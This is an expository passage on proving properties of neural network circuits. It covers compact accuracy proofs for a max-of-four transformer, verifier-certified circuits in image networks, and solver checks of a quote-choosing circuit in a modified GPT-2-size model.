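Testing more strings shrinks a sampling bound but never brings it to zero. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy and use an interpretation of the network to shorten the proof. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no MLP.

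People first prove that, for any network with this architecture, a certain calculation on its weights gives a lower bound on its accuracy. A computer then performs the calculation on one network's weights, which guarantees a minimum accuracy for that network over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, each counted equally. The simplest such calculation is to run the network on every sequence.

Under this interpretation, the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the sequence 5, 20, 23, 22, the 23 would get about 76% of the attention, the 22 about 22%, and the other two very little.

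The cubic proof avoids most of the 16.8 million cases by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the network is right on 5, 5, 23, 22 and 20, 20, 23, 22, and on the other simple sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on 5, 20, 23, 22. Roughly, this is because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 20 can't help a wrong answer more than the worse of the two does alone. If one of the simple sequences fails, the proof counts every sequence that depends on it as wrong, including many that the network gets right.

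| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and its average guarantee over the 151 networks is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the average guarantee by a further 25 points.

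It loses so much because it examines parts of the network separately and replaces each unexplained part with the value that harms the answer most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose two parts both add to the right answer's lead. For some inputs they add 10 and 0, and for the others 0 and 10. The lead is always 10, but taking each part's worst case separately gives a lead of 0, which never occurs. The averaging step moves the predictable share of one part's contribution into the other before the worst case is taken, and in this example it restores the full 10. Researchers who know which quantities hardly vary can tell where the step will help.

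More accurate interpretations also gave stronger guarantees. Some of the proofs use the approximation that the head's attention scores depend on a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind, guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks where this approximation was more accurate.

The theorem bounds the trained network's accuracy but doesn't establish that the interpretation is correct. Running the network on every sequence gives the best guarantee and uses no interpretation. A random sample would also give a tighter accuracy figure than the cubic proof, though with a small chance of being wrong. The proof adds certainty and lets us grade an interpretation by the size of the bound it supports. Even the 70.2% figure is far above the 6.1% accuracy of always answering 63.

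Doubling the range of numbers would multiply the computation by about 32 for the full enumeration, 8 for the cubic proof and 4 for the sub-cubic proof. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because they could not feasibly enumerate longer ones. Worst-case errors are a more serious obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and simplifying the product as a whole causes only a small error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

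A similar proof for the depth-four bracket program would have to show that the pruned parts could never reverse one of its answers. On long strings an answer can depend on a tiny difference in shares, so even a small error could reverse it. That network also has an MLP and layer normalisation, which the proofs of Gross and colleagues don't cover.

### Agreement across a continuous region

The work of Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, comes closer to proving that a circuit matches its network. They study image networks, whose inputs vary continuously, and require

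|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

where x is a given image and z may differ from it by up to ε in every pixel. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then ask a verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. The verifier works with ranges of values instead of single inputs, so one answer covers infinitely many images. The search for a circuit removes components one by one, and makes a removal permanent only if the verifier can certify what is left.

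For comparison, they ran the same search but checked each removal only on the given images, usually three per circuit. Afterwards they tested whether these circuits met the condition in the whole region:

| Images | Components in network | Ordinary circuits that passed | Average size, ordinary / certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 2,971 s |
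| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runways | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits passed, as certification guarantees, with only a few more components. The ordinary search took less than half a second per circuit. Three images are a very small sample, so the comparison doesn't show how well circuits chosen on thousands of images would do.

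For the three classification tasks, the guarantee covers only the logit of the correct class. On handwritten digits, that logit may differ by up to 2 between circuit and network, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much the other logits differ, so the two could still predict different digits. The regions are also small, since each pixel in the digit task can change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 components.

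Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee covers the values that replace the removed components. They certify that, on the given images, the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every set of values those components could take on any input in the region. Circuits found by replacing the components with zeros or averages met this condition only 33% to 63% of the time.

Hadad and colleagues also prove under what conditions removing components one at a time leads to a circuit from which nothing more can be removed. This method can fail if two components cancel, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The expression equals x, and removing either of the first two terms changes it, but removing both does not. A search that tries one term at a time would keep all three. This can't happen if adding components to an adequate circuit always leaves it adequate.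 They show that requiring both guarantees at once ensures this property, under some further conditions.

For formal languages, a continuous region around one string is less useful. A small region around a string's embeddings contains no other string, so certifying it would show that the match holds under small numerical changes, but not that it holds for any untested string. The second guarantee would apply more naturally, because one could fix the string and let the removed components vary.

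The main barrier is the computing time that verification needs. Verification is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise linear functions, so the worst-case time is expected to grow exponentially with network size. The largest network here has 72 components at the level the search used. Hadad and colleagues tested no transformers, and write that these remain a major challenge for verifiers.

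### A solver check on 1,280 prompts

Somani makes verification feasible by changing the transformer. The method uses a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If the conditions describe an input on which a circuit and a reference program disagree, the solver either finds one or proves that none exists. In one experiment, a short program for choosing a closing quote agreed with a circuit on every example in a dataset. A solver then compared the program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit and found an input on which the program was wrong, a double quote between two exclamation marks.

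Ordinary attention is hard for a solver because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Somani therefore altered a network of GPT-2's size in several steps:

1. Train it with piecewise linear replacements for softmax and for the MLPs' activation function.
2. Remove layer normalisation through further training.
3. Replace the attention pattern of two heads with short programs that select positions by symbol and location.
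4. Freeze every other weight and retrain only the matrices through which these two heads read and write.

The fourth step can't create a new route around the programs, because everything it changes disappears when the two heads are switched off. A search then found a circuit with three edges, running from the embedding to the first MLP, then to one of the program heads and on to the output. It chooses between a single and a double closing quote. Somani verified four properties on 1,280 fixed prompts:

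| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The circuit chooses the same quote as a reference program | All 1,280 prompts |
| Irrelevant changes to the text don't alter the choice | All 1,280 prompts |
| Setting an edge to zero changes some choice | 640 prompts for each edge |
| Changing every entry of the final vector by up to 0.01 doesn't alter the choice | All 1,280 prompts |

The first property compares the circuit with a reference program, not with the network. The altered network did choose the same quotes on all 1,280 prompts, but Somani measured this by running it and doesn't count it among the formal results. Running the circuit on each prompt would also be enough to compare its choices with the program's, as Somani acknowledges. The fourth property is different, because it covers infinitely many changes to the final vector. If u and v are the unembedding rows for the two quotes, the choice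 is safe for changes up to

lead of the chosen quote's logit / sum of the absolute entries of u − v

The smallest such value on any prompt was 0.0151, which is above the required 0.01.

The result applies to the altered network, these prompts and the choice between two symbols. Somani also kept a counterexample that the solver found on a short input outside the set. Within the set, the circuit isn't the network's only way of choosing a quote. Before any program was installed, switching off both original heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct. The verified circuit is adequate and has no idle edges, but another adequate circuit may exist. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

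The final check took 67 seconds, including about 0.04 seconds for each prompt. At that speed, checking every string of 40 brackets would take about 1,400 years. A new set of prompts needs new calculations. Somani has not verified a bracket circuit in a network of this size.
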